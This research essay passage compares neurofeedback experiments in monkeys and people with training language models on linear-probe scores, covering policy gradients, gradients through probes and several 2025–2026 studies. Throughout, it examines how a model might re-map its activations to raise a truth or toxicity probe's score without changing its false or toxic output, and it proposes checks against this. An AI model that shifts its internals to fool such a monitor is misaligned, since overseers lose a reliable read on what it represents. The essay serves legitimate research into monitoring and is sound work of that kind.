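The comparison with the brain works best when a network gets only a score, and worst when training uses the readout's formula to adjust the network. The networks here are language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called activations. The weights, or connection strengths, determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true.

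### The parts of the comparison

A linear probe does the same arithmetic as a linear BCI decoder, with activations in place of firing rates. The other parts correspond less exactly:

| In the brain experiments | In a language model | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder | Linear probe | A decoder defines how the cursor moves, while a probe only estimates whether a concept is present |
| Re-aiming | Writing text for which the concept really is active | Researchers can read the text, but usually have to infer an animal's aim |
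| Re-mapping | Changing the activations that go with the same text | Training can change every layer at once |
| Indirect neurons | Activations that the probe ignores | A probe usually gives some weight to every unit in its layer |

Suppose a network has to name the capital of Australia, and a truth probe adds up units A and B but ignores unit C. With invented activations:

| | Answer | A | B | C | Probe: A + B |
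| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Sydney | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After re-aiming | Canberra | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| After re-mapping | Sydney | 4 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The probe's score is 8 in both of the last two rows. We can distinguish them by the answer and unit C, much as Hwang and colleagues used indirect neurons to help detect re-aiming in monkeys.

If a monkey's neuron changes its tuning to push the cursor up, the cursor does go up, which is what the experimenter wanted. But if an artificial network re-maps its activity to get a high score from a truth probe, its claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is still false. Training the theta/beta ratio in ADHD is a closer comparison, because there too the reward depended on a sign of the desired outcome rather than the outcome itself.

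A real probe rarely gives a unit zero weight, but many combined changes across units leave its output the same. In a layer with 4,000 units, one probe leaves 3,999 independent directions for these output-null changes, far more than the monkeys' ten shared dimensions allowed.

### A score, or the formula behind it

In reinforcement learning, a network writes several responses, each response gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The usual method is a policy gradient:

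change in weights = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × direction that makes this text more likely

If the reward is a probe's score, the probe affects only the size and sign of each weight update. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review, explains that policy gradients therefore never pass back through the probe, although activations can still change as a side effect.

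Suppose a network gives a true answer half the time and a false one otherwise, and the probe scores the true answer 0.9 and the false one 0.2. The average reward is 0.55. Giving the true answer 80 percent of the time would raise it to 0.76. Changing the activations so that the false answer also scores 0.9 would raise it to 0.9, with no change in the network's answers. A standard policy gradient includes only the effect of changing how often the network gives each answer.

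The alternative is to put the probe inside the quantity that training minimises. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with a small language model:

loss = error in predicting text + λ × probe's estimate that the text is toxic

The researchers set λ to 1 and kept the probe fixed. The gradient then passes back through the probe, so the probe's weights determine how training changes each activation. If the probe has a weight of 2 for unit A and −1 for unit B, the quickest way to lower its score is to lower A by twice as much as B is raised.

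No animal or person in the experiments described so far received this information. A brain might use an estimate of the decoder, but the estimate would be imperfect. In Portes and colleagues' simulations, learning worked as long as the estimate partly matched the real decoder, and was faster when the match was better. Training with a gradient through the probe is equivalent to having a perfect estimate from the first update.

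However, a scalar reward doesn't guarantee that a representation stays the same. Under a learning rule based on noise and reward, random variation in a neuron's firing lets the reward change that neuron's tuning.

In a language model, random variation normally comes from the choice of tokens, which produces different texts rather than different activations for the same text. In a brain, neurons' activity varies even when the animal intends the same movement. A scalar reward should therefore favour re-aiming more strongly in a language model than in a brain, but this is an inference from how the methods work and needs an experimental test.

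### Feedback without any change in the weights

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) made the link to neurofeedback explicit in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. They prompted Llama and Qwen models with up to 256 example sentences, each labelled 0 or 1. They set the labels by averaging the model's activations over each sentence, measuring the average along one direction and splitting the results into two groups. One direction came from a probe that separated moral from immoral behaviour. Others were principal components, ranging from the direction in which activations vary most to directions in which they vary much less.

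The researchers then asked the model to imitate one of the labels. In one version the model wrote a new sentence, and in the other the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only its activations. The activations moved in the requested direction in both versions, but much less when the model couldn't choose the words. Control was better for the moral direction than for the principal components, and better for components that explained more of the variation. It was also imprecise, since prompts aimed at one of the larger components usually moved it less than prompts aimed at something else did.

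Ji-An and colleagues compare the limited set of controllable directions with the intrinsic manifold. The comparison is reasonable, since a monkey also finds it easier to use patterns that its neurons already produce. But the model made only one attempt at each task and received no reward, so this was closer to following an instruction than to operant conditioning.

Ji-An and colleagues suggest that animals can control single neurons because training lasts for hours or days, which gives synapses time to change. But Fetz and Finocchio's monkey learned within minutes to fire a cell while its muscles stayed silent, and researchers disagree about whether synapses in the motor cortex change that quickly. Ji-An and colleagues propose blocking long-term synaptic change with drugs during neurofeedback. If an animal could still learn, its learning would be more like a language model's use of a prompt,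 which leaves the weights unchanged.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that a model could do the first version without access to its own activations, by noticing that sentences labelled 1 are about kindness and writing another sentence about kindness. They call this mechanism "trivial", which is fair if the question is whether a model can sense its own activations. But it would still be a good way to earn a reward, and it corresponds to what the monkey studies call re-aiming.

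Their own experiment was closer to decoded neurofeedback. A model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and raise a score between 0 and 100, without knowing what the score measured. They tested four models with probes for sentiment, morality and truth. They rewarded a high probe output in one condition and a low one in another, and gave random scores in the third.

With the sentiment probe at the middle layer, the output rose in all three conditions. Anyone who ran only the first condition would have mistaken this rise for learning. Similarly, children in the ADHD trial improved with sham feedback. Aoki and colleagues compared the two opposite rewards in 120 tests, half using the probe's output and half using the model's own description of the sentence. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 tests, but every effect was small.

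In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) directly tested Aoki and colleagues' objection. They had one model write the sentences and computed the score from another model's activations. If a model had special access to its own activations, it should raise its own score more than an equally capable other model could.

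The experiment used 42 readouts, most of which had no obvious meaning, on a scale where 100 points covered nearly the whole normal range. After 20 turns, one model had moved its own readouts by an average of 24 points and another by 11, compared with sessions with random scores. Outside writers of similar ability did about as well. The models evidently learned from the scores which sentences to write.

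When the researchers fixed the sentence, seven of ten models showed no control. The other three scored up to 2 points higher when told to raise their scores than when told to lower them. The text was identical, so these models must have processed it differently in response to the feedback. Some models therefore seem able to partly control their activations within a prompt without changing their behaviour, but choosing different text has a much larger effect.

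### Probe scores as rewards

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did change the weights. They wanted a language model to make fewer false claims and to retract or correct the ones it made. Checking each correction with a large model and web searches is expensive, so they fitted probes to predict the result of that check. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by ratings for being legible and on topic. Their employer, Goodfire, describes using such readouts to guide training as a move towards "closed-loop control".

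The full system produced 58 percent fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from a change in the model's ordinary writing. Another 13 came from corrections inserted as it wrote, and 35 came from the corrections making the text that followed more accurate. The system also used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate corrections, so reward alone did not produce the 58 percent reduction.

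During training, the probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text. For a monkey, this would be like getting juice for the activity that its movements would have produced before training began. Re-mapping would then bring no reward, so the monkey would have to change its movements, just as the language model has to change its text.

After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. The corrections selected this way were about as good as those selected using the original model's activations. This suggests that the probes could still rank corrections after training, though the comparison used only one training run. The comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the reward had depended on the trained model's own activations, since the design removed any direct benefit from shifting them.

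Wehner and Fritz tried both kinds of training. For the scalar kind, the original model wrote five replies to each toxic comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and training made the first more likely relative to the second. For comparison, a separate text classifier picked the replies instead. For the gradient kind, they trained the model to predict toxic comments, with or without the probe's penalty.

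They then measured how well probes detected toxicity inside the trained models, using AUC. This is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers did not use the "held-out" probes in training, and they fitted the last group of probes from scratch afterwards.

| Training | Toxic replies per 100 | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
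| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies picked by text classifier | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Replies picked by one probe | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Replies picked by ten probes | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Predicting toxic text, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Predicting toxic text, gradient through probes | 35 | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

The model gave about 23 toxic replies per 100 before training. The scalar method reduced this and left the probes accurate. Training with the text classifier reduced the probes' accuracy more, even though it didn't use a probe. Representations can evidently shift a good deal without a rewarded readout, so a drop in a probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that using the probe as a reward caused the drop.

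With gradients through the probes, the training probes were 0.016 to 0.032 less accurate than without the penalty. Held-out probes lost 0.010 to 0.014, while new probes did at least about as well as before. This is roughly what one would expect if the activations had moved slightly relative to the old probes but still contained the information. However, the differences are tiny, and Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe their results as noisy. The penalty's effect on toxicity amounts to three replies across 100 test comments.

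Probe rewards don't always work this well. In a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that performance collapsed when a highly accurate probe became part of the reward.

### What holds the old representation in place

A monkey may get only a few hundred attempts with a new decoder in a session. Each of Prasad and colleagues' 360 training steps could use a whole batch of responses and adjust weights throughout the model. An animal's synapses probably can't change in such a coordinated way. But animals practised for weeks before changes in individual neurons became large, so a short training run that leaves a probe intact is weak evidence that a much longer one would too.

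Engineers can also limit how far a network changes. Wehner and Fritz trained a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. Their scalar method also penalized the model when its word choices differed too much from the original model's. Such a penalty restricts what the network writes, but it doesn't directly restrict changes in its activations that have no effect on the output.

Some reinforcement learning hardly changes a model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary comparison of models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. The similarity of their activations was at least 0.9998, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction, and a probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from these models.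 But they do show that a probe may still work after training because the training barely changed the activations.

An animal also keeps using its neurons for their old functions, such as reaching or seeing, so ordinary experience could correct a change in tuning that made these worse. A language model learns only from the training engineers give it, and reinforcement learning often replaces the text-prediction training that formed its representations. Later layers still depend on the activations the probe reads, which should discourage large shifts, but training can adjust those layers at the same time.

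*In highly contingent defense of interpretability in the loop* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the brain has a further safeguard. People can feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering, so some of the brain's own reward signals must depend on beliefs. Byrnes suggests that prediction errors train those beliefs, while reward trains a separate system of desires. Reward could then change what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that the reward depends on. He regards this as a major difference from language models.

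The idea fits Jeon and colleagues' finding that visual tuning survived reward, but it is a simplified theory that those experiments didn't test. It is also harder to apply to the motor cortex, where individual neurons changed over weeks of practice. Byrnes accepts that the separation doesn't give complete protection, because the brain can still learn to repeat a plan that happens to earn the reward without the intended belief.

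### Checks for a rewarded network

The brain experiments suggest measuring what the probed units respond to outside the rewarded task, before and after training. This is easier in a network, because researchers can save a copy before training, record every unit and give both versions the same text. If the probe's score on that text hasn't changed, any higher scores during training must have come from what the network now writes. If the score has changed, the representation has shifted. Giving a second copy the same amount of training without the probe reward would show how much the representation shifts anyway, as repeated measurements before training did in the mouse visual cortex.

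The test texts should include some that look nothing like the training task. A neuron can have one tuning for a BCI and another for reaching, and training might likewise change a network's activations only on prompts that resemble the training task. Researchers also need a measure of the concept that doesn't use the probe, like the visual search in the attention experiment. Carneiro, in *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, found that an activation measure of sycophancy and another model's judgement of the text reliably disagreed about the same responses.

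A stable response still wouldn't show that the units have the same effect on the network's behaviour. To test that, researchers could add the same amount of activation along the probe's direction in both versions of the network and compare what they write. This is equivalent to stimulating a neuron before and after conditioning, but without the difficulty of finding the same cell again.

In an artificial network, comparing the rewarded probe with probes that training didn't use is the counterpart of comparing direct with indirect neurons. The unrewarded probes should detect the same concept equally well before training, and some should use other layers. If all the probes' scores rise together and the network's behaviour changes to match, re-aiming is the likely explanation. If only the rewarded probe's score rises, the change is probably specific to that readout. In that case, fitting a new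 probe after training shows whether the concept is still there in another form, but the new probe's success wouldn't mean that the old one still measures the concept.

An animal keeps learning from daily life after the reward stops, but a network's weights stay as they are until someone trains it again. A proper washout would therefore continue training the network on the original task without the probe reward, alongside a copy that never had that reward. Researchers should compare the two networks' activations as well as their performance, because Losey and colleagues' monkeys controlled a familiar decoder well when they returned to it, but with different neural activity. They could then train both networks with the probe reward. If the previously rewarded network learned faster, it had kept some of what it learned before, even if its activations on the original task looked normal.
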